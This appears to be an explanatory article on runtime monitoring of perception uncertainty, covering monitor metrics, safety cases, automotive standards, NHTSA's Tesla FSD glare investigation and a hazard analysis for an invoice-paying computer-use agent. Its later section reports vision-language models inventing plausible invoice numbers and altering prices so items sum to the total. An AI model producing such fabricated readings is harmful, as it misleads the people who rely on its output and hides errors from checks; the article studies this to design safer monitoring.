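# Runtime monitoring of perception uncertainty in safety cases for AI agents

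## Degraded sensing, uncertainty, monitors and safety cases

Runtime monitoring of perception uncertainty means checking, while an AI system is operating, whether its perception is reliable enough to act on. Engineers of automated vehicles have done this for years, because a car that misreads its camera images can kill someone. AI agents that run on a vision-language model (VLM) also need it. A VLM takes images and text as input and produces text, which can encode actions. For instance, a computer-use agent operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A developer can justify trust in such a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

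Degraded sensing is a hazard for both cars and AI agents. It occurs when the images a system receives are misleading or contain too little information for its task, because of fog, glare, blur, occlusion, low resolution or a stale screenshot.

### A blinded car and a misplaced click

Glare from a low sun can hide the vehicle ahead from a car's camera, so the software finds no obstacle and the car keeps its speed. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance system, FSD, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla had added software to detect when the cameras see poorly. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either failed to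 detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine. The investigation was still open in July 2026, and NHTSA had not yet determined whether FSD has a defect.

A computer-use agent can choose the right button from a screenshot of a web page and still miss it, because a banner that loads while the model computes can push the button down the page. Chen and Wang (2026) tested this in *One Step, Four Clocks*, with the banner loading two seconds after the page. Clicks at the button's original position succeeded in 0 of 100 trials. When the controller took the position from a newer screenshot, without calling the model again, clicks succeeded in 100 of 100. A blurred screenshot can also cause a wrong click, if "Delete" and "Deselect" look alike at low resolution.

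Chen and Wang built their tasks to expose timing failures, so their results don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and execution on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, which is long enough for such failures to occur. Ordinary interface problems also cause failures. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on web and mobile tasks with and without disturbances such as pop-ups and delayed rendering, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The disturbances lowered every agent's success rate, by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its score without them. Some of the 42 disturbances change how controls respond or what labels mean, so the whole loss can't be attributed to degraded images.

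An accurate but slow detector is of little use, whether the agent is driving a car or clicking in an interface. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognize an obscured view once it appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. Chen and Wang similarly divide a click into four moments: when the interface changes, when a new observation becomes available, when the decision becomes final, and when the application receives the action.

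Automotive safety standards have terms for the parts of this problem. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns a system's limitation into hazardous behaviour, such as low sun for a car or the loading banner for the agent. The operating domain, called the operational design domain for vehicles, is the stated set of conditions under which the developers intend a system to work. A car's domain might include daylight but exclude dense fog, and an agent's might include only one company's expense software. A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer perform its task safely. It is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that keeps the remaining risk low, such as a car stopped on the hard shoulder or a form left unsent. An agent's simplest fallback is often abstention, which means declining to answer or act because the evidence is insufficient.

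Whether sensing is degraded depends on the equipment and the task. NHTSA limits its definition of reduced visibility to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may deal with darkness and wipers with rain. Similarly, a screenshot too coarse for reading a six-digit code may be adequate for finding a search box.

### From image to belief

Perception is the step from an image to a belief about the world, such as "there is a lorry forty metres ahead" or "the Save button is here". Here, "belief" means whatever the system treats as true when it chooses an action. Degraded sensing can cause perception to fail by making the image worse, but the model can also misread a good image.

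Software between the screen and the model is another source of error. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a desktop agent with a tool that always reported a display of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. Such an agent may receive a sharp screenshot and still be wrong about where things are on the screen. The study traces 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen evidence that was nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. A monitor that measured only blur and brightness would pass many of these images.

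### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

In May 2016 an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, which led to the first fatal crash involving such a system. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) argues that a system able to assign high uncertainty to its wrong predictions might have made a better decision. The paper distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty.

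Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, such as sensor noise or motion blur. In one study's experiments, it was high at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, for example because nothing in its training data resembled the scene. In one of the study's street images, the model failed to mark out a footpath. Only epistemic uncertainty was high there, so an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty alone would not have flagged the error. For VLMs, aleatoric uncertainty also includes ambiguity between image and text. *FUSE* (2026), for example, counts an image that several descriptions fit equally well as a source of it.

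The usual formula expresses the split through entropy, written H, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Let Y be the answer that the model must predict, D its training data, and J some unknown fact about the world that bears on the answer. Averaged over possible datasets,

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if J were known. The second term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between J and Y, which is how much knowing J would reduce the uncertainty.

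*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the formula conflicts with the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In the simplest counterexample, all the training inputs are of one type, and their labels are coin flips that carry no information about J. The model must then predict the label of an input of another type, which equals J. One full bit of uncertainty remains however many examples of the first type the model receives, and the formula classes all of it as epistemic. A single example of the second type removes it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which observations are available. For example, years of recordings made by a fleet of cars only at midday could provide little information about low sun.

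This correction is useful for thinking about degraded images. Training cannot recover a digit that blur has erased from a screenshot, but a new or zoomed-in screenshot may show it clearly. An agent can often take another screenshot, unlike a model that sorts a fixed set of photographs.

A stale screenshot doesn't fit well into either category. The image is sharp and of a familiar kind, and the model may read it without error. Any score computed from that image alone is the same whether or not the banner has since moved the button.

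### Self-uncertainty and external monitors

Self-uncertainty is an estimate of possible error taken from the acting model's own outputs, internal activity or repeated predictions. One form is internal confidence, which a program computes from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens (the word fragments it produces). Another is verbalized confidence, which the model states in words or as a number when asked. A program can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ.

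Uncertainty estimates may change little when an image is bad, and may not show why the model is uncertain. *Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) reports that semantic entropy rises only slightly when researchers blur the image, and that it does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

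An external monitor is a separate component that evaluates the input, the output or the result of an action without relying on the acting model's confidence. In the system that Su and colleagues built, for example, a small model monitors the screen while a much larger one reasons. The small model answers fixed questions, such as whether the button the agent is about to click is still present and uncovered. If the answers cross a fixed threshold, the software discards the pending click.

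An ensemble is a group of models, usually trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. If the system acts on the group's combined prediction, the group is the acting model and its disagreement is self-uncertainty, even though the method uses several models. A second model that only checks the first is an external monitor. Young shows that ensemble disagreement shrinks to zero under some training regimes while epistemic uncertainty remains, and that under others it reflects the networks' random starting values.

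The other border case is a probe, a small classifier that developers train separately to predict errors from the acting model's internal activity. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) class monitors by how they fit into the system, and they count a monitor as external even if it reads a model's internal representation. A probe belongs with self-uncertainty if monitors are classed by the source of their evidence, because its evidence comes from the acting model. If glare has removed a pedestrian from the image, the model's internal activity may contain no trace of the pedestrian for the probe to detect.

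Ferreira and colleagues also recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects incorrect predictions. They warn against flagging every input that looks unlike the training data, because some unfamiliar images cause no errors and models also make mistakes on familiar ones.

### Scoring a monitor

In an invented example, an agent makes 20 clicks, 18 right and two wrong. Before each click, a monitor gives a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises a flag if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

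| Click | Outcome | Risk score | Flag at threshold 0.6 | Flag at threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | right | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| C | right | 0.5 | no | yes |
| D | wrong | 0.4 | no | yes |
| E | right | 0.3 | no | yes |
| 15 others | right | 0.1 each | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.6, the monitor flags clicks A and B. Click A was wrong, but click B was right, so the flag on B is a false alarm. Click D was wrong but was not flagged, so it is a miss. Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, here one of two, or 0.5. Recall is the share of errors that the monitor flags, also one of two. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both errors and raises recall to 1, but false alarms increase from one to three and precision falls to 0.4.

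Precision also depends on how rare errors are. At the lower threshold, the monitor flags three of the 18 correct clicks, or one in six. If the agent made only one error in 1,000 clicks and the monitor's rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 167 flags. Only one would mark a real error, so a person who had to review the flags would soon stop checking them.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random error as riskier than a random correct output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two errors and 18 correct clicks make 36 pairs. Click A outranks all 18 correct clicks and D outranks 16 of them, so the AUROC is 34/36, or 0.94. But a monitor in use needs a single threshold, and at the first threshold this one missed half the errors despite its high AUROC.

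Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Suppose the agent reports a confidence of 0.9 for each of the 20 clicks. It was right on 18 of them, exactly 90%, so its calibration on this set looks perfect. But the two errors, A and D, have the same confidence as the correct clicks. Every pair of an error and a correct click is therefore a tie, and since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold on this confidence can only stop all 20 clicks or none of them.

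The monitor has the opposite fault. It ranks the clicks well but overestimates the number of errors. If its scores are read as probabilities of error, they add up to 4.3 expected mistakes, more than twice the actual number. Good calibration helps a developer predict how many errors will occur in a thousand clicks, but stopping a particular harmful click requires a score that differs from those of the harmless ones.

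### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has a claim about the system, evidence such as test results or logs, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Full templates add layers of sub-claims, but the skeleton fits in three lines. The system and the figures here are again invented:

- Claim: when the agent files expense reports in the company's web form, an outdated screenshot spoils fewer than 1 report in 1,000.
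- Argument: the form changes just before the final click in 4% of reports, and a monitor with a fresh screenshot stops all but 0.7% of those clicks, which leaves about 3 spoiled reports in 10,000.
- Evidence: logs of 10,000 reports with 400 such changes, and a test of 2,000 deliberately outdated clicks, of which the monitor stopped 1,986.

The arithmetic is correct, but multiplying a rate from the logs by a rate from the test is valid only if the changes in the test resemble those in real use. If the testers moved buttons by half a screen and the live form moves them by a few pixels, the monitor may miss far more than 0.7%. The form could also change after the monitor takes its fresh screenshot but before the click arrives, a failure that Chen and Wang call *invalidated*. The test would not reveal this failure if all its changes came before the check.

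The claim also does not cover false alarms, so a monitor that blocked every report would satisfy it, even though the company's agent would then file no reports.

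## How automotive engineering handles degraded sensing

Automotive engineers treat a broken camera and a camera dazzled by bright light as separate safety problems. The broken camera falls under ISO 26262, an international standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Systems that work as designed but are still dangerous because the design has limits, such as the dazzled camera, fall under ISO 21448. Engineers usually call it SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

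### Faults and limitations

Suppose a loose cable freezes the picture from a car's camera. Under ISO 26262, published in 2011 with a major revision in 2018, engineers rate the resulting hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well a driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. Level D has the strictest requirements, including a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in about 100 million hours of operation.

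A target like that makes sense for cables and chips, because engineers can test large numbers of them and measure how often they fail, but it makes little sense for glare. A healthy camera pointed at a low sun may show a white patch where a lorry is standing, and it will do so again whenever the sun, road and lorry are in the same positions. The camera still passes its self-test, and an identical replacement would have the same problem.

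ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, calls such a limit a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency can be in performance, as when the sensor cannot handle the brightness, or in the specification, as when nobody wrote down what the car should do with a washed-out picture. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving well.

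Some cases fall under both standards. If the heater that keeps a camera's window clear burns out, the fault is electrical, but the fogged image looks much like one taken in fog. A monitor that measures contrast can detect both problems without identifying the cause. The developer still has to know the cause, because the frequency of heater failures is estimated from component tests and the frequency of fog from weather and road data.

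### Sun glare, step by step

A motorway assistant, for example, might steer and brake at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h) using a forward camera and no radar, while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. An engineer who applies ISO 21448 to this system starts from the harm and works back to the conditions that could lead to it, such as sun glare in the camera.

The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a slow or stationary vehicle in its lane. At 90 km/h the crash could be fatal, and a driver who has come to trust the assistant may react late. At this stage the team also decides how rare such an event must be. ISO 21448 does not specify a limit, so the team has to justify its own, for instance by comparison with human drivers. It helps to set the limit before the test results arrive, because a team that already knows its camera's miss rate will be tempted to call that rate acceptable.

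Next the team looks for functional insufficiencies that could produce the hazard even when nothing in the car has failed. An image sensor covers a limited range of brightness, and a pixel at its maximum value doesn't record what was behind the glare. The software that finds vehicles may also be less reliable when the sun is low, perhaps because few of its training images show those conditions. And if the specification only called for detection "in daylight", the developers may never have decided whether that includes driving into a sunset.

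A triggering condition has to be specific enough to reproduce. A better description than "glare", for example, would be a sun less than ten degrees above the horizon and nearly straight ahead, a film of dirt on the windscreen, and a pale vehicle stationary in the lane. Each may be harmless alone. Engineers find such combinations by studying the physics of the sensor, crash records, and recorded drives in which the software lost track of an object that a person could still see.

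Once the team knows the causes, it can change the design. It could choose a sensor with a wider brightness range or add a radar, which sunlight does not blind. It could also exclude low sun from the operating domain, but this only protects people if the car checks for low sun. The team then needs a numerical requirement for any glare that these changes don't address. For example, if glare cuts the distance at which the camera can detect a stationary car to 100 m, the assistant must begin full braking within 1.9 seconds.

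The monitor must detect the glare in time. It might count saturated pixels, or use the time, the map and the car's heading to predict that the next bend will face the sun. The fallback depends on what the monitor finds. For this car, the simplest is to alert the driver and slow to a speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can see.

ISO 21448 separates scenarios that developers know to be hazardous from hazardous scenarios they have not yet thought of, so validation has two parts. For the known ones, the team can park a pale car on a test track at sunset, or replay recorded drives through the software. The unknown ones require long and varied driving. If hazardous misses occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a team that has seen no misses needs this chance to be at most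 0.05, so T must be at least about 3/λ. Showing a rate below one miss in 100,000 hours of glare therefore takes about 300,000 hours of glare without a miss. If glare takes up 2% of ordinary driving, that is 15 million hours on the road.

Teams shorten testing by seeking out glare, which works only if that glare resembles what customers encounter. Nobody can be sure of that beforehand, so the ISO 21448 process continues after the car goes on sale. The developer collects field data, looks for triggering conditions that the analysis missed, and returns to the earlier steps when it finds one. The car therefore has to record enough data for someone to recognize glare events afterwards, including those the monitor didn't flag.

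### How much time the monitor has

The figure of 1.9 seconds in the requirement comes from the stopping distance. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop. At 25 m/s, with firm braking of 6 m/s², that is 625/12, or about 52 m. If the car can see 100 m ahead, 48 m remain for everything that happens before the brakes bite, and at 25 m/s the car covers 48 m in 1.9 seconds. For a visible distance d, the time available is

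t = d/v − v/2a.

The budget changes quickly with the conditions.

| Speed | Visible distance | Braking | Stopping distance | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 100 m | 6 m/s² | 52 m | 1.9 s |
| 25 m/s | 150 m | 6 m/s² | 52 m | 3.9 s |
| 25 m/s | 50 m | 6 m/s² | 52 m | none |
| 25 m/s | 100 m | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 104 m | none |
| 15 m/s | 100 m | 6 m/s² | 19 m | 5.4 s |

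In the rows with no time left, even a perfect and instantaneous monitor cannot prevent a collision with a stationary object at the edge of visibility, because the car was already going too fast when it entered the fog or reached the ice. The car has to slow down earlier, in response to a forecast or the first thin haze. A monitor that triggers only once the image is clearly bad will trigger too late.

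Fog and glare use up the budget in different ways. In uniform fog, the camera can still detect nearby objects, so the 100 m is a real sight distance that moves with the car. Heavy glare can hide the whole road ahead from the camera. The car must then rely on its memory of the stretch that was clear a moment earlier, and it uses up that stretch at 25 m per second. The same formula applies, but time is measured from the moment the view disappears. The memory is also unreliable, since another vehicle may pull into the lane.

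The functional safety standard ISO 26262 defines a similar time budget, called the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the time from a fault to the earliest harm the fault could cause if nothing intervened. The system must both detect the fault and react to it within that interval.

Handing the car back to a person takes much longer than 1.9 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its own stopping manoeuvre. At 25 m/s, the car travels 250 m in that time and needs about 302 m in total to stop. With 100 m of visibility and the same brakes, a ten-second wait is safe only up to about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. A car that hands over in poor visibility therefore has to slow down while it waits for the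 driver.

A driver who is already watching the road responds sooner. US highway designers allow 2.5 seconds for an ordinary driver to notice a hazard and start braking, but even that is too long. If an alert sounds the moment the view fails and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the car travels 62.5 m before it starts to brake and hits an obstacle at 100 m at about 48 km/h. Drivers may see through glare that defeats the camera, or notice the sun well before any alert. But a design that relies on this depends on the driver's attention, and the alert contributes little.

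### Newer standards and the UN rules

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are based on conventional engineering, in which people write the rules a system follows. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends them to machine learning in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and the monitoring of a trained model in use. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO issues before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

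The standards organization UL first published UL 4600 in 2020, and the third edition dates from 2023. It requires developers of autonomous products that run without human supervision to write a safety case, which an assessor then checks against long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the case should address. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for a glare detector, so the developer has to propose a measure and defend it.

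Unlike these documents, UN vehicle regulations are themselves binding on manufacturers in the countries that apply them. Regulation No. 157 took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h and was extended to 130 km/h in 2023. It requires manufacturers to have a strategy for detecting and compensating for environmental conditions that shorten the sensors' range. The system might, for example, refuse to switch on, hand control back to the driver, or slow down. Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance systems that require the driver to stay engaged. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, which would require a safety case and reports from vehicles in service. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum was scheduled to vote on it in June 2026.

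The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of requiring this approval before sale, and NHTSA can investigate suspected defects afterwards. Its documents on Tesla are therefore among the few detailed public accounts of a regulator examining a degraded-sensing monitor in use on the road.

### Tesla's degradation detector

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cars with both cameras and radar to cars with cameras alone, a design it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed a degradation detection system as part of the change and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update. In SOTIF terms, Tesla removed the radar, which glare does not affect, and added a monitor for the cameras that glare can degrade.

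On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report crashes involving driving automation. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the detector. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

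The suspected defect changed during the investigation. When NHTSA opened case PE24031 in October 2024, it described the problem as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent that November, described the alleged defect as FSD's failure to fully detect such conditions or respond to them. By March 2026, the agency had narrowed it to the detector, which allegedly fails to recognize when conditions such as fog degrade the cameras' view and to give the driver an appropriate, timely warning.

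In its first information request, NHTSA also raised the possibility that drivers in the four original crashes hadn't known they were responsible for choosing the operating domain. FSD is a partial automation system, so the driver has to judge whether a foggy road is suitable for it. To do that, the driver needs some idea of how clear the camera images are, which they can't get by looking through the windscreen.

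In the material Tesla supplied, NHTSA found more crashes with the same missing or late alerts. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is the hazard of the hypothetical motorway assistant, where the monitor fails at the same time as the perception it is supposed to check.

Tesla estimated that the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes, but this is weaker evidence for either side than it may appear. An alert that comes a second earlier changes the record of a crash, but at 25 m/s it may not prevent the crash or change its outcome. By Tesla's own account, the update would not have helped in the other six crashes. On the other hand, nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails, because drives on which it warned in time and the driver took over produced no crash report. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has covered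 in glare, fog or dust, either.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The final SOTIF step depends on this kind of crash record. If a developer cannot reliably identify crashes involving glare, it cannot tell whether its glare monitor works, and its low crash count is poor evidence of safety.

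On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters, describes this as a step the agency must take before it can pursue a recall. The estimated number of cars covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, partly because the new case includes later model years. NHTSA also added six recent incidents that may be related, and extended its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". NHTSA is still investigating these allegations, and the upgrade is not a finding that FSD has a defect.

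### The July 2026 request as a specification

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. The letter does not cite ISO 21448, but its seventh request is close to a specification for any monitor of degraded sensing. It asks Tesla to sort reduced visibility conditions into those that FSD recognizes and drives through, those in which it disengages, and those it cannot recognize. Where the response depends on severity, Tesla must give the deciding factors. For conditions that lead to disengagement, NHTSA wants a series of time intervals and a description of any braking or steering by then.

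Invented answers for the motorway assistant show how the items fit together.

| Item | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| From glare entering the view to recognition | 0.6 s |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | 0.2 s |
| From recognition to the driver alert | 0.2 s |
| From the alert to disengagement | 10 s, or sooner if the driver takes over |
| Control actions before disengagement | full braking, 0.3 s after the decision |
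| Conditions the system cannot recognize | thin, even haze that lowers contrast across the whole image |

With these figures, braking starts 1.1 seconds after the glare appears. The car travels about 28 m before braking and 52 m while braking, so it stops with 20 m to spare. Without automatic braking, and with everything else unchanged, the alert comes after 0.8 seconds, the driver takes another 2.5 seconds to brake, and the car reaches the obstacle at about 73 km/h. The monitor is equally fast in both cases, so a specification that gave only the recognition time would not show whether the car can stop in time.

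The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. A developer can list the conditions that the detector missed in tests and work out others from what the detector measures. For instance, a detector that looks for saturated pixels will pass an evenly grey image. But the list includes only the blind spots that somebody has found. It is useful only if the developer acts on it, perhaps by excluding thin haze from the domain or adding another sensor to detect it.

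NHTSA also requested the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, together with measures of severity such as visibility range or fog density. These distances are the values of d in the time budget, and they are needed to judge whether a recognition time of 0.6 seconds is fast enough.

The agency also asks for the detector's threshold, its counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or airborne dust. It asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking or slowing in poor visibility, and about any effect on missed detections. Phantom braking is dangerous and annoys customers, so a manufacturer has good reason to raise the threshold. Raising it also causes more missed detections, which a developer who tracks only complaints about false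 braking will not see.

A warning can become weaker even if the detector does not change. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and has requested any study of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice and respond to the alert. A driver who is looking at the road, as the system requires, may not see a silent yellow message on a screen. The change could lengthen the driver's 2.5 seconds in the time budget without changing any interval inside the software.

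NHTSA's letter also covers misuse. The agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk claimed that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a video about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A manufacturer that advertises driving in a whiteout can reasonably foresee that some customers will try it. In its final request, NHTSA asks which forms of misuse Tesla considered during development and what it did about them.

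### Tesla's position

Tesla argues for using cameras alone because a second sensor can make perception worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that safety was more probable with cameras alone. The argument has some merit, since older automotive radars have difficulty telling a stationary car from a bridge or a road sign, and software that relies on them may brake unnecessarily. In the same messages, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's writer disputes this and had pointed him to models on the market.

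The argument is about average performance, so both it and the allegation could be right. A camera-only car might crash less often overall and still give its driver no warning when the sun blinds its cameras.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If so, Tesla has removed a triggering condition, which is better than detecting it. The claim does not extend to fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results, and an assessment of whether the capability would have improved detection in each crash. It has also asked whether Tesla adjusted the detector's thresholds because of photon counting. An improved camera could justify fewer alerts if the improvement holds in all the conditions where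 the alerts used to appear.

An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted in response to the first information request, may bear on both points. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has demanded the related messages and test records. Electrek says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but the contents are not public and Electrek is guessing from the title.

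Most of Tesla's defence is not public either. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could learn from them how FSD works and how Tesla analyses its effectiveness. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's estimate of three crashes in nine only through the agency's summary, and cannot check how the company arrived at it.

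Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, driver alerts and false braking. The answer to the request for the time intervals and the unrecognizable conditions was still due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, there was no known public version of Tesla's answers and no known decision to close the case or seek a recall.

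## What can go wrong when a general AI agent relies on images

A developer can analyse the hazards of an agent that uses a computer the same way as those of the motorway assistant. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent opens each invoice in a browser and reads the supplier, invoice number, date and amount from a screenshot. It then types them into the accounting software and clicks "Pay". A VLM rented from an outside provider reads the screenshots and chooses the clicks.

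### The invoice agent's operating domain

The invoice agent's operating domain might look like this:

- Applications: the accounting software and a document viewer, in one browser, with no access to email or the bank's website.
- Display: 1920 by 1080 pixels, at 100% zoom.
- Documents: one-page invoices in English and in pounds, with day-first dates, scanned at 200 dots per inch or better.
- Permitted actions: entering and paying invoices of up to £10,000 from suppliers already on file. The agent may not add suppliers or change bank details.
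- Setting: nobody else works in the payment queue while the agent runs.

As with low sun, something has to check these limits. A program can read the zoom level from the browser and the resolution from the scanned file, but it may not detect that a colleague has opened the queue on another computer. Permissions are the easiest to enforce. If the agent's login cannot edit bank details, the agent cannot change them, however badly the model reads the screen.

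### Severity, and the hazard table

ISO 26262 sorts harm into four classes, from no injuries to fatal ones. Nearly every mistake by an invoice agent would fall into the lowest class, and there is no equivalent standard for misdirected payments or deleted files. A developer can instead rank a mistake by who is able to undo it:

1. The agent can undo it alone.
2. Company staff can undo it.
3. Undoing it depends on someone outside the company.
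4. Nobody can undo it.

A mistake also moves up one level if the same cause affects many invoices before anyone notices. The scale doesn't account for the amount of money, which the £10,000 limit has to control separately.

Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. If the software sends the day's payments to the bank at 6 p.m., staff can still cancel a wrong payment at 4 p.m., but by the next morning they need the supplier's cooperation to reverse it. The ratings below assume that nobody notices the error before 6 p.m.

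| Triggering condition | Misperception | Harmful action | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor image: faint scan | A 1 in the amount looks like a 7 | Pays £7,150 instead of £1,150 | 3 |
| Poor image: creased copy of an invoice already paid | The model fills in a plausible invoice number | The duplicate check finds no match, and the agent pays again | 3 |
| Poor image: low resolution | "Hensel Ltd" looks like "Henzel Ltd" | Pays the wrong firm, which also receives the other firm's order details | 4 |
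| Occlusion: a pop-up covers the word "disputed" | The invoice appears to be approved | Pays a disputed invoice | 3 |
| Changed layout: an update resets the zoom to 125% | "Save draft" seems to be where it was before | Submits 80 unfinished payments | 4 |
| Stale screenshot: a colleague's approval re-sorts the queue | The third row seems to hold the same invoice as before | Pays an invoice that was on hold | 3 |
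| Stale screenshot: the confirmation page loads slowly | The first click seems to have failed | Clicks "Pay" again and pays twice | 3 |
| Identical screens: two subsidiaries use the same form | The session seems to belong to the first subsidiary | Pays from the wrong subsidiary's account | 2 |

Most rows reach level 3 because the agent's job is to send money out of the company. An agent that only prepared payments for a person to release would have mostly level 2 hazards, if the person actually checked them. Images made to deceive, such as forged invoices or web pages with hidden instructions, are a security problem that reliability monitors do not solve.

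### Poor images and invented text

The errors in the first two rows occur even when the image is good. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, collected 10,656 receipts, tickets and invoices and had people check that each was legible. They compared the errors of Gemini 3 Pro with those of a small Qwen model they had trained for the task. Both models made errors most often on the invoice number. Qwen confused digits such as 1 and 7, and Gemini often made up a plausible number when the document had none.

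Gemini invented 516 values in all and Qwen 248. Qwen's most common error was omitting a value, which it did 849 times. For a payment agent, an omission is usually the safer error, because the software can reject a form with an empty field but will accept an invented number in the right format.

The models sometimes also changed an item's price, or added a tax that wasn't on the invoice, so that the items added up to the total. An accountant would normally catch a misread price by adding up the items, but here the sum matches the total, so a monitor that only checked the arithmetic would pass the invoice.

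Models also make mistakes with names and dates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that small models reading cheques misspelled payees where letters look alike, such as s and z or g and y. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, copied every string that resembled a date, which produced 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones. Newer models may read cheques better.

A VLM can produce such errors because it uses context to read. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, VLMs combine what is visible with typical wording. This helps on clean pages, but on badly degraded ones the model may fill a gap with fluent text that was never there. A conventional text recognizer is more likely to turn a smudge into gibberish, which a person can spot.

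To test for this, a tester has to know which characters are still legible. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added simulated blur, occlusion and low contrast to invoices, identity cards and prescriptions, and marked which parts could still be read reliably. With these labels, a tester can tell a correct reading from a lucky guess. Wang and colleagues added no degradation, so their counts don't show how much worse the errors get on a faint scan.

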